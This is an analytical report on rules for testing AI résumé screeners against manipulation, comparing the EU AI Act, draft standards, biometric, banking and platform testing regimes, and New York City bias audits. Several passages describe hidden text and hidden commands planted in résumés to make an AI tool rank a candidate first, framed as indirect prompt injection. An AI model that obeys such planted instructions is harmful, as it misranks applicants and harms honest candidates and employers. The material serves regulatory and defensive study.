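The type of trick also matters. Someone who invents a certificate in visible text has lied to the employer, but the tool has read the résumé correctly, so there is probably no vulnerability to exploit. Hidden text is more likely to exploit one, though in some cases the vulnerability may not be specific to AI. As a test, Nolte and colleagues propose asking whether the vulnerability would disappear if a non-AI program replaced the AI model. A hidden command to rank the candidate first would have no effect on a simple keyword filter, so the vulnerability it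 exploits is specific to AI. A hidden list of skills would fool the filter too, so by this test the vulnerability is not specific to AI.

Zhang and colleagues found that hidden text in real résumés rarely contains a command. Most cases would therefore fall under the fifth paragraph's general duty to withstand the exploitation of vulnerabilities, and perhaps not under its list of AI-specific attacks. A provider that tested only for hidden commands could claim to have covered the list without testing for the more common hidden text that contains no command.

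### Who checks

The provider will be the first, and perhaps the only one, to judge whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Before putting the system on the market, it must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system complies. For hiring tools, the European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control, "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric ones, such as remote facial recognition, can currently involve a notified body.

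According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, then examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the product meets the requirements, including those in Articles 10 and 15. The EU therefore lets the provider judge whether it has met the requirement to protect against attack, whereas New York City at least requires an independent auditor.

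The Act does not require anyone to publish test results. The reports stay in the technical documentation, which is open to authorities but not to the public. Providers of hiring tools will have to file their instructions for use in a public EU database, so an applicant may be able to learn what accuracy a provider declares and what circumstances could weaken the tool's cybersecurity. The applicant would not learn how testers attacked the tool or how often they succeeded.

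A provider must repeat the conformity assessment if it substantially modifies the system. The discovery of a new way to attack the system does not trigger a reassessment, because the system itself has not changed. The provider must still monitor the system after release and keep its performance consistent, but here too it mostly checks its own work.

National market surveillance authorities will supervise most hiring tools, and the Commission's AI Office will supervise those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Breaches of Article 15 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. Public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. An equality body could therefore find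 a weak robustness test while looking for evidence of bias.

The Commission can require outside assessment for hiring systems. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether enough notified bodies have the capacity to carry out the assessments. It will have little evidence about internal control for some time, since a provider that tests badly is also unlikely to find and report its own failures.

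### The express duty of adversarial testing in Article 55

The Act places an explicit duty to test models by attacking them on a different set of companies, the providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These are the most capable models of the kind behind chatbots. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, these providers must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The duty has applied since 2 August 2025.

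Providers of high-risk systems have a looser obligation. Article 15 states the result they must achieve, and Article 9, on risk management, requires them to test the system before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Neither article requires testers to attack the system. A careful provider would probably try adversarial examples on a résumé tool anyway, because it would be hard to show that the tool resists them otherwise. A less careful provider could describe its text filters, run its accuracy tests on ordinary résumés and argue that this was appropriate to the risk.

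Many vendors build their hiring tools on another company's general-purpose model, but they can't rely on that company's Article 55 tests. Those tests are meant to find systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety or society. Testing whether a model will give weapons instructions reveals very little about whether white text hidden in a résumé moves a candidate up a list. It also doesn't cover the vendor's own PDF converter, prompt or scoring rule, any of which could introduce or remove the weakness.

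The Omnibus makes cooperation somewhat easier. The vendor and its model supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply with the Act, and either can be fined if they don't. That could give the vendor what it needs for a proper test, but it does not require the vendor to run one.

### The draft standards

Most of the missing detail will have to come from harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. Providers may choose another method, but they must then show that it meets those requirements.

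The draft standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282. It went out for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*. National standards bodies comment and vote during this stage. The draft was still there in mid-2026, when publication was forecast for 12 January 2027. Publication alone would not create the presumption of compliance, which also requires citation in the Official Journal.

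The draft covers both organisational and technical solutions, although the paragraph it supports mentions only technical ones. It is also meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate. A provider would assess the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then select measures for each attack that Article 15 names. The contents page also lists a clause on verification and testing, with headings for adversarial testing, red teaming and the assumptions testers make about an attacker's knowledge. If the final text keeps these as requirements, a provider who follows the standard will have to carry out something much closer to a security test than anything the Act itself requires.

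CEN-CENELEC's draft definitions would cover at least some doctored résumés. The draft defines indirect prompt injection as an attack that embeds instructions in data a system later processes, and it lists documents as one possible source of that data. A résumé with a hidden command fits this definition almost exactly. A hidden list of skills contains no instructions, so it would be covered only if it counted as model evasion, which the draft defines more broadly as altering a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs. But the draft's introduction repeats the Act's phrase "unauthorized third parties", and a provider could still use the narrow reading of that phrase to argue that applicants are outside the scope.

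The draft leaves much more to the provider's judgement. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The heading for acceptance criteria, which should determine when a system has passed, shares one page with red-team testing and three other headings, which leaves little room for numerical pass marks. A standard that covers every high-risk system from exam graders to border controls could hardly set one attack success rate for all of them, so a résumé-screening vendor would probably have to choose its own.

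CEN and CENELEC are preparing separate standards on accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) and on managing bias (prEN 18283). These could specify which metrics providers should report, but are unlikely to specify how good the results must be. Nolte and colleagues expect standards to offer guidance on processes and metrics without prescribing a particular balance between accuracy and robustness. Providers would then have to choose the balance themselves and document their reasons.

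This could easily lead to checks on whether paperwork exists. The German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS has published a catalogue that turns the Act's duties into yes-or-no questions. One question in its *Article 15* is whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions, so a provider whose tool failed every test could truthfully answer yes.

Some providers may not need prEN 18282. A system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and meets its essential requirements counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration under that law covers them. Certification under the 2019 Cybersecurity Act can have a similar effect. Both laws deal mainly with conventional security, such as patching known flaws and controlling access. The AI Act's recitals do expect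 assessments under the Cyber Resilience Act to consider adversarial attacks, and it is doubtful whether that law covers a hiring tool offered purely as an online service. Still, a vendor with a certificate for good conventional security might assume it needs to do nothing more.

### The delay to December 2027 and August 2028

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July. The duties will now apply to hiring tools and the Act's other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council cited the late arrival of standards as one of the main reasons, along with delays in setting up national authorities.

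No provider has yet had to complete a conformity assessment for a hiring tool, so there is no record of how providers interpret Article 15 or how strictly authorities enforce it. Providers are already allowed to use sensitive data for bias checks, partly so that they can prepare. The Omnibus has no equivalent provision to encourage early testing against attackers.

Many tools will stay outside the rules even after December 2027. A system already on the market by then must comply only if its design later changes significantly. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a résumé screener in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model to new customers without meeting Article 15. Vendors update their software often, and replacing the underlying language model would probably count as a significant change, but smaller updates might not. Systems intended for use by public authorities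 must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

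## Rules in other fields that require testing against attackers

Outside hiring, some rules cover testing against attackers in detail. The European Union requires its most important banks to let testers attack their live systems, and an international standard describes how to test face and fingerprint readers with fakes. The EU's rules for the largest online platforms and Singapore's voluntary AI framework also cover manipulation, but call for much less testing.

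### Fake faces and fingerprints

A bank that lets customers open an account with a selfie has to distinguish a live face from a photograph, a mask or a video on a screen. Holding up a photograph is a presentation attack, which means presenting something to a biometric sensor to interfere with the system. The attacker may be an impostor, who wants the system to take them for someone else, or a concealer, who wants it not to recognise them, such as a banned gambler trying to get back into a casino. A successful impostor usually costs the bank or the person they impersonate money.

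ISO/IEC 30107-3, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023), sets out how to test for these attacks. Testers present fakes and real people to the system and calculate two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate, calculated separately for each kind of fake, is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of genuine attempts that the detector mistakes for attacks. If a laboratory presents 200 silicone fingers and the detector accepts ten, the first rate is 5%.

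Neither rate means much alone, because a detector that rejected everyone would have a 0% error rate on attacks and a 100% error rate on genuine users. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a vendor's guide to the standard, notes that a system tuned to let fewer attacks through will refuse more genuine users.

Testers calculate the attack rate separately for each kind of fake because an average can hide a total failure. In ISO's example, a laboratory tries ten kinds of fake on two systems. System A catches every fake of nine kinds and none of the tenth, so it catches 90% overall. System B catches 85% of every kind. System A has the better average, but anyone who learns about the tenth kind can get past it every time. So ISO also defines an error rate for the most successful kind of fake available to an attacker of a given ability. For an attacker who could make all ten kinds, that rate would be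 100% for System A and 15% for System B. A résumé screener that removed white text but missed text hidden behind an image would have the same weakness as System A.

A fake that gets past the detector still has to match the victim. If the detector misses 20% of masks and the matching software accepts half of those, the impostor succeeds in 10% of attempts. ISO has a separate rate for the system as a whole, which would be 10% in this example. The 2023 edition added a combined figure, which is that rate plus the share of genuine users the system wrongly rejects. If the system rejected 3% of genuine users, the combined figure would be 13%.

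These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, as ISO itself explains. An ordinary accuracy test uses a representative sample of people, so its error rates should hold for other people too. Testers cannot draw a representative sample of attacks, because no complete list of attacks exists. Varying just the material, thickness and moisture of a fake finger produces tens of thousands of kinds, and error rates measured on those kinds do not carry over to a new material. A more skilful laboratory might also get more fakes of the same kind past the detector. If a tester presents 100 fakes of one kind and the system catches them all, the true error rate for that kind could still be about 3%, and the result gives no estimate for other kinds.

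Even a slight change to the hardware or software can make old measurements useless, and ISO notes that testers often cannot automate the testing. Retesting should be easier for résumé tools, because a tester can save a set of doctored résumés and resubmit them after every update.

ISO wrote the standard for vendors as well as test laboratories, so a vendor can test its own product. The standard sets no pass mark and no penalty for a bad result. VU Security notes that the "levels" often attributed to it belong to a testing programme run by iBeta, a laboratory. The standard is compulsory only when a buyer, certification scheme or regulator requires it, and whoever requires it must decide how many successful attacks are too many. It covers only attacks at the sensor, so it does not cover someone who bypasses the camera and feeds a fake video directly into the software.

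The biometrics industry measures demographic differences too. In 2019 NIST reported on 189 face recognition algorithms and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for some groups than for others. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a separate standard for measuring such differences, ISO/IEC 19795-10, in 2024.

The rate at which a detector refuses genuine users matters for both fairness and security. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of one group's attempts and 4% of another's. The acceptance rates are 99% and 96%, so the impact ratio is 0.97, which easily satisfies the four-fifths rule even though the detector wrongly flags the second group four times as often. A laboratory that reported only the overall refusal rate would miss this disparity, and an auditor who calculated only the impact ratio would probably consider the detector fair.

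### Threat-led penetration tests of banks

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to test their computer systems. All but the smallest must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year, using independent testers, who may be employees. The act's list of suitable tests includes both questionnaires and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in.

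Companies that matter most to the financial system must also carry out a threat-led penetration test, normally at least every three years. The testers attack the company's live systems, imitating attackers who might realistically target it, such as criminals trying to steal money or a foreign state trying to stop payments. A successful real attack would harm the company and might also harm its customers and other companies that depend on it.

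*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the testing method in detail, following an earlier European framework called TIBER-EU. It applies by default to systemically important banks, the largest insurers and trading venues, and payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year, although authorities can exempt a company when its risks do not justify a test.

The test begins when the authority notifies the company, which appoints a small control team to manage the test. The staff who defend the company's systems aren't told, because knowing would make them more alert than usual and the result misleading. An outside threat intelligence provider then studies who might attack the company and how, and proposes scenarios. The control team's leader selects at least three, at most one of which may be based on a speculative future threat.

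The testers then have at least 12 weeks to reach agreed targets, called flags, inside the company's systems. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. Without this help, a strong outer defence would keep them from testing the inner ones. Afterwards the testers and defenders replay the attack together.

These rules specify who must identify the current threats, because legislators could not have listed every way to break into a bank, and any list would soon have been out of date. The authority must approve the resulting threat report before the attack begins, and it also approves the scope and the test plan.

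The authority can also block unsuitable testers. An outside team normally needs a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming, two more testers with at least two years each, and references from at least five earlier assignments. New York City requires no specific qualification for bias auditors. Banks classified as significant must always use outside testers for threat-led tests. Other companies may use their own staff for two out of every three tests if the authority agrees.

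Companies are not graded pass or fail. If the testers reach a flag, the company must identify the root cause and submit a plan that states what it will fix, by when and who is responsible. The authority's attestation confirms only that the company carried out the test as required, so a bank with poor defences can receive the same attestation as one that stopped every attack. Not grading companies may be sensible, since a bank that could fail would have more reason to look for weak testers. National authorities can still penalise a company that breaks the rules, for example by skipping the test.

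The Commission based details such as the 12-week minimum on experience with TIBER-EU, but it is hard to know how well these tests work. The results are confidential, and outsiders can't easily check whether companies suffer fewer successful attacks after a test. The detailed rules took effect only in July 2025, so the first three-year cycle is not over.

A 12-week covert operation would be excessive for a résumé screener, which a tester could probe with a few hundred doctored files. DORA's provision for pooled testing seems a more useful model. Banks that rely on the same outside technology provider can arrange one test of that provider together. Many employers likewise buy the same screening tool, and paying separately for the same attacks would make little sense.

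### Yearly audits of online platforms

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year how their services contribute to systemic risks. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections or public health. Under *Article 34*, as reproduced by Prighter, companies must also analyse how "intentional manipulation of their service, including by inauthentic use or automated exploitation" influences these risks.

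The attackers here are people who run fake accounts or bot networks. They mainly harm other users and the public, for example voters who keep seeing a candidate's videos because bots have made the videos look popular. The platform may lose little and might even gain traffic. Hiring is more like this case than the banking one, because an applicant who tricks a screening tool mainly harms the honest applicant who would have got the interview.

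Every year, an independent auditor must check whether the company has met its duties under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). The EU's audit rules require a "reasonable level of assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence that the auditor hasn't missed a misstatement. Under the rules, misstatements include deliberate omissions and errors in any testing environment the company provides, so the auditor has to consider whether the company has set up a special version of its system that behaves better than the one its users see.

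Article 34 requires platforms to analyse manipulation, but it does not oblige anyone to attempt it, for example by creating a thousand fake accounts and measuring how far their posts spread. A platform could instead study past bot campaigns, describe its detection software and conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. The auditor may run tests, and the results count as evidence alongside documents and interviews.

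The Digital Services Act also leaves open what kinds of manipulation to look for. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* points out that Articles 34 and 35 do not mention disinformation, and that the recitals mention fake accounts and coordinated manipulation only as examples. The consensus that disinformation is a major systemic risk came from years of research and discussion among experts. The methods are also unsettled. *Doing Audits Right* (2025) compares the pros and cons of different ways to sample and analyse content for these audits. New York City's auditors do not face this choice because the city gives them the formula.

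A company whose audit opinion is not fully positive has one month to explain what it will change or justify not following the auditor's recommendations. It must also publish its risk assessment and the audit report, though it can remove confidential information. The Commission can fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA. In December 2024, after Romania's presidential election, it opened proceedings against TikTok over election risks, including coordinated manipulation of the platform's recommendations. The regulator can therefore enforce the clause on manipulation, even though the clause does not require a test.

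It is much less clear whether the assessments reduce manipulation. AlgorithmWatch complained in *Researching Systemic Risks under the DSA* (2024) that outside researchers had far less information than others involved and that there was no clear plan for everyone to learn from the results. It thought this could determine whether the system worked well within a few years, after many years or never.

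### Singapore's AI Verify

Singapore's voluntary AI Verify framework covers fairness and robustness in one document. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* sets out checks under 11 principles, which companies can use on their own systems or give to outside auditors. A government agency launched the framework in 2022, and the foundation, a subsidiary of that agency, extended the checks to generative AI in May 2025.

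Under the robustness principle, a system should resist attacks and manipulation attempts by "third party malicious actors". The framework doesn't specify who these actors are, so a company has to write its own threat model. Who is harmed by an attack also depends on the system. The framework also asks companies to consider whether "user adaptation" could invalidate the data or assumptions used to train the system. This is particularly relevant to hiring, where it could include applicants who learn what a résumé screener rewards, whether or not they are malicious.

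The AI Verify Foundation's framework has ten robustness checks and six fairness checks for generative AI, and nine robustness checks and ten fairness checks for older kinds of AI. But most of the robustness checks require documents. The check on user adaptation and adversarial attacks requires a description of the system's intended uses, risks and limitations. Another check concerns methods of resisting known attacks, and a company can satisfy it by documenting a decision not to adopt them. Companies answer each check with yes, no or not applicable, so a company could answer yes to both of these without having attacked its system.

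The foundation also offers software that runs tests. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, the fairness tests compare eight measures between groups, including the false negative rate, which for a hiring tool would be the share of suitable applicants it rejects. The robustness tests compare a model's accuracy on the original data and on altered data.

AI Verify Foundation's *Robustness Toolbox* describes how the software alters the data with an algorithm called a boundary attack. The algorithm adds enough random noise to an example that the model gets it wrong, then reduces the noise for as long as the answer stays wrong. The resulting example resembles the original but still produces a wrong answer. The attack requires no knowledge of how the model works. It was designed for images, and the foundation cautions that its use on tables of data is "not well-tested".

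The algorithm would be a poor fit for tables of applicants for another reason. It might find that changing someone's experience from 6 years to 5.7 flips the decision, which reveals an unstable model but isn't something an applicant would try. It would also miss white text hidden in a PDF, because it alters data that other software has already extracted. Companies that use language models can use a separate tool, Project Moonshot, which supports red teaming.

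AI Verify Foundation's *Minimising Biases in Hiring* describes how X0PA, a recruitment software company, spent about two weeks learning to use AI Verify and then ran fairness checks on its applicant tracking system. *Savos Featured in AI Verify Foundation's Global AI Assurance Case Studies* (2026), an announcement by impress.ai, another recruitment software company, describes a later exercise with the testing company Asenion that covered résumé scoring, bias and adversarial testing of impress.ai's hiring agent, Savos. A vendor can evidently get fairness and adversarial testing in one exercise. But the account comes from the vendor, and companies that volunteer for such an exercise are probably more confident in their products than most.

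Singapore is also trying to increase the supply of competent testers. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes a programme to accredit outside firms, which might serve industries including hiring. The AI Verify Foundation recognises these firms as having the technical skills to assess AI systems within a defined scope. This could make a good adversarial test easier to buy, but nobody has to buy one, and the framework does not penalise companies for bad results.

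Other governments' guidelines give fairness a clearer priority. In the Digital Transformation Agency's standard for AI in the Australian government, agencies "must" test for fairness and bias under *Statement 27*, but "should" undertake adversarial testing under *Statement 28*. They must also test for incorrect or harmful inputs. This might reveal some of the same weaknesses, but an agency could do it without imitating an attacker.

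### The regimes compared

DORA is the only regime in the table that requires companies to let testers attack their live systems, and Local Law 144 is the only one that requires them to publish fairness figures from an outside auditor. In the last column, "failure" means that the system or its assessment turns out badly, not that the company skipped the check. The EU AI Act entries describe duties that do not yet apply to hiring tools.

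| Regime | Fairness measured | Hostile inputs named | Hostile testing required | Outside tester | Results published | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 (biometrics) | No, a separate standard covers it | Yes | Yes, for anyone who follows the standard | Optional | Not required | None in the standard; the buyer or certifier decides |
| DORA (finance) | No | Yes, through threat intelligence | Yes, normally every three years for selected companies | Always for significant banks; at least every third test for others | No | Plan to fix each weakness |
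| Digital Services Act (platforms) | No set metric; risks to fundamental rights assessed | Yes | No, only analysis | Yes, yearly auditor | Yes, without confidential parts | Response to the auditor; possible fines of up to 6% of turnover |
| AI Verify (voluntary) | Yes, company chooses the metric | Yes | No | Optional | Optional | None |
| Local Law 144 | Yes, impact ratios | No | No | Yes, yearly auditor | Yes, summary | None under this law |
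| EEOC guidance (withdrawn) | Encouraged, using selection rates | No | No | No | No | Possible liability under Title VII |
| EU AI Act (hiring tools) | Bias checks on data, no set metric | Yes, in Article 15 | Not expressly; Article 55 requires it only for the most capable general-purpose models | No | No | Correction or withdrawal; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

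## What published bias audits contain

The bias audit summaries that employers post under New York City's hiring law consist mostly of selection rates and impact ratios by sex and race. Two research teams that collected the summaries mention no test in which an auditor tried to manipulate a hiring tool, although neither team was looking for such tests.

### The 116 audits and their data

The city keeps no public collection of audits. Gerchick and colleagues therefore spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors, and by early November 2024 they had 44 reports. A report can cover several tools or positions, so they counted each combination of tool and position as a separate audit, for a total of 116. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, wrote more than half of the reports.

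Nearly all the audits gave figures only for the groups that the law names. The researchers read the reports as well as extracting the tables, and they kept notes on unusual or badly done ones, so they would probably have noticed a section on hidden text, though they could easily have missed a sentence or two. Their dataset has a row for each demographic group's result, so it would not capture a test of manipulation.

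BABL AI audited the plagiarism detector of HackerRank, a company that sells programming tests, in 2023 and 2024. Applicants do not want to be flagged, so the law's formula compares how often the tool flags each group. That comparison does not measure whether the detector catches people who copy. A detector that flagged 5% of applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 for every large group but would miss about 95% of the plagiarists.

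Three quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the type in the other 9%. In one audit based on test data, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a Python function that picks random numbers from a range. Because random scores don't favour any group, the ratios will be near 1 with enough imaginary applicants, whatever the tool does. To test for manipulation, an auditor would instead have the tool score made-up résumés.

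The historical data have a different weakness, because employers may pool their records. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seem to share some underlying results. An applicant to one of these companies often can't tell how much of the data came from that company.

Pooling data from several employers can hide a disparity completely. Suppose one employer's version of a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, while another's advances 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women. Each employer has an impact ratio of 0.67, but the pooled ratio is 1.

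53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined. The 53% is less serious than it sounds, because a full audit can contain more than twenty ratios, some of them for very small groups. When Gerchick and colleagues treated the breakdowns by sex, by race and by both as separate sets of results, 23% of the sets included a ratio below 0.8.

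### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. Several audits left out far more people for this reason than they included. The law requires auditors to state how many people they left out but not to estimate the effect of leaving them out, so Gerchick and colleagues estimated it themselves.

They take one group at a time and suppose that all the applicants with missing data belong to it. Call the number of missing applicants x, the group's known applicants n, and the known applicants who advanced s. The group's selection rate must then satisfy:

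s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

A group's selection rate is at its lower limit if none of the missing applicants advanced, and at its upper limit if they all did. Dividing each limit by the highest group's reported rate gives a range for the impact ratio.

For example, suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. The reported ratio is 0.9. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 45/120 = 0.375 and the ratio would be 0.75. If all 20 of these women advanced, the ratio would be 1.08.

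On this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. In the example, this second assumption would make ten of the 20 missing applicants women, and the lowest possible ratio would be (45/110) / 0.5 = 0.82.

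The 28% figure seems more realistic, though people who decline to state their race may well differ from those who do. Auditors could often narrow the range, because an employer's records should show how many of the unidentified applicants advanced. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report this number.

Missing data would also hide most signs of manipulation in an impact ratio. If one more man in the example got through by using hidden text, the ratio would fall from 0.90 to 0.88. Even under the milder assumption, the missing data alone could put the ratio anywhere from 0.82 to 1.00.

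### Employers that post nothing

Most employers have not posted an audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked what the students found and confirmed audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report.

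An employer that posts nothing may still be obeying the law. It might have no AEDT, or it might use one but give more weight to a recruiter's opinion, which can take the tool outside the law's definition. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not. An employer may also send its notices by email, or post its audit somewhere the students did not find.

Other explanations, such as not knowing about the law or keeping a bad result private, would be violations. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", since an outsider can count only the employers that comply. They also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

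The posted audits may also be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample were below 0.8. Auditors told interviewers in a related study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search, and the researchers could not establish why.

Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad result. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for breaking the city's law at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit with the published ratios as evidence could cost much more. The agency that imposes the fines may also never notice a missing audit.

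Nine low ratios out of 386 is a much smaller share than the 53% of audits found to have at least one, partly because an audit can contain many ratios. If every ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being low, an audit with 20 ratios would have about a 38% chance of containing at least one. Wright and colleagues' sample may also have been more favourable, since it had only 13 different reports, all from the law's first few months.

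### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits.

In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt write that the 17 issues concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Their list does not include manipulation. The Comptroller was checking compliance with the city's law, which does not require testing for it. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which conducts these audits and so has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

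The city relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and the Comptroller's staff tested this by calling the 311 hotline. Three quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point is weak, because an agency that doesn't receive complaints will see little evidence of non-compliance.

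DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the agency no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller believes DCWP has this power and rarely uses it.

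One recommendation that DCWP accepted, to use interviews and demonstrations of AEDTs where appropriate, could matter for robustness. An inspector at a demonstration could ask the vendor to run the same résumé with and without hidden text, which would take a few minutes. The law sets no penalty for a bad result, so the inspector would probably have no formal reason to ask.

In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation (2026) included the review's findings among three developments that employers using AI should know about.

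### The audit of pymetrics

The most likely exception to the pattern is an audit of Pymetrics, a hiring software vendor, conducted before the law took effect. Pymetrics had applicants play twelve short games and used the results to predict who resembled an employer's best staff. In the summer of 2020, computer scientists at Northeastern University examined its source code and data with the company's cooperation. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the audit, which included attempts to trick the system.

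The audit tested pymetrics' claim that every model it released complied with the four-fifths rule. To build a model for an employer, pymetrics typically compared game results from 50 to 100 of the employer's high performers with results from a broader sample of players. It then tested the model on a separate "bias group", usually more than 10,000 earlier players with equal numbers from each demographic group. If the lowest impact ratio was not above 0.8, pymetrics was supposed to keep searching for a better model or abandon the attempt.

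The auditors tried to get a biased model past this check. In their threat model, the attacker was a dishonest employer who could alter the training data at will. The employer might supply results only from employees of one race and sex, or have one person play the games 50 times and invent performance records for 50 imaginary employees. The attacks failed because all paths through the code included the fairness check, so the system either corrected for the bad data or failed to produce a model it could release.

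The auditors found a gap that a dishonest pymetrics employee could have used. A data scientist could upload a model without checking it for bias, and the company's servers would not run the check either. Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

This adversarial test had a stated threat model, but it examined whether an employer could get round the fairness check, not whether an applicant could get a better score than they deserved. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the report to the company by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, lists what the audit left out. The auditors did not run penetration tests or red-team reviews, pose as job seekers, or examine whether the games measure ability. The audit therefore provides no evidence on whether applicants could improve their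 scores by copying a strategy from an online forum or asking a friend to play.

The auditors' work on missing data shows how a fairness auditor and a security tester might examine the same step differently. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. Some groups had more gaps than others, so the auditors tried several other ways of filling them, but the impact ratios did not change substantially. A security tester would also have asked whether an applicant could benefit from skipping a game on purpose. If pymetrics filled gaps in applicants' results the same way, someone who expected to do badly at one game might have got an average result by not playing it.

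The pymetrics audit had unusually strong safeguards for a project that the vendor paid for. The university received the money as a grant before the auditors delivered their findings, and the auditors published the contract and kept the right to publish bad results. They also hid their methods from the company during the work. But they agreed in advance not to question the company's choice of fairness metric, and four of the conference paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. According to the paper, these four did not alter the audit's methods or results.

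Even this careful audit may not have predicted how fair the tool would be in use. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4 million applications screened by a single vendor's algorithms. According to Stanford Report (2026), the vendor was pymetrics and the applications dated from 2018 to 2022. About 26% of Black applicants' applications and 15% of Asian applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' finding that combining positions into occupational groups was enough to hide the problem.

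This does not show that the Northeastern team made a mistake. The team examined a check that pymetrics ran before releasing a model, and warned that the bias group might not resemble the applicants for a particular job. Applicants trying to beat the games would presumably have resembled it even less.

Tricks could also be more useful when many employers use the same vendor. In the same data, 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. If one vendor's models tend to reject the same people, the same tricks may also work across those models, so an applicant could reuse a successful one with other employers.

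### Academic audits and private tests

Wilson and colleagues cite audits of many systems outside hiring, including search engines, online shops, advertising, ride-hailing, face recognition and predictive policing. Several tested whether a system treats groups or individuals differently, such as whether résumé search engines rank women lower or whether shops charge customers different prices. The list is background to one audit, not a systematic count, so it can't establish what share of academic audits examine manipulation. It does suggest that discrimination is a central concern of the field.

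Common audit tools have a similar limitation. LIME and SHAP, which Wilson and colleagues mention as aids to auditing, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. An auditor using them on a résumé screener might find that the word "Kubernetes" raises a candidate's score more than five years of experience does. That would be a good reason to test unsuitable résumés with the word added, but the auditor would have to run that test separately.

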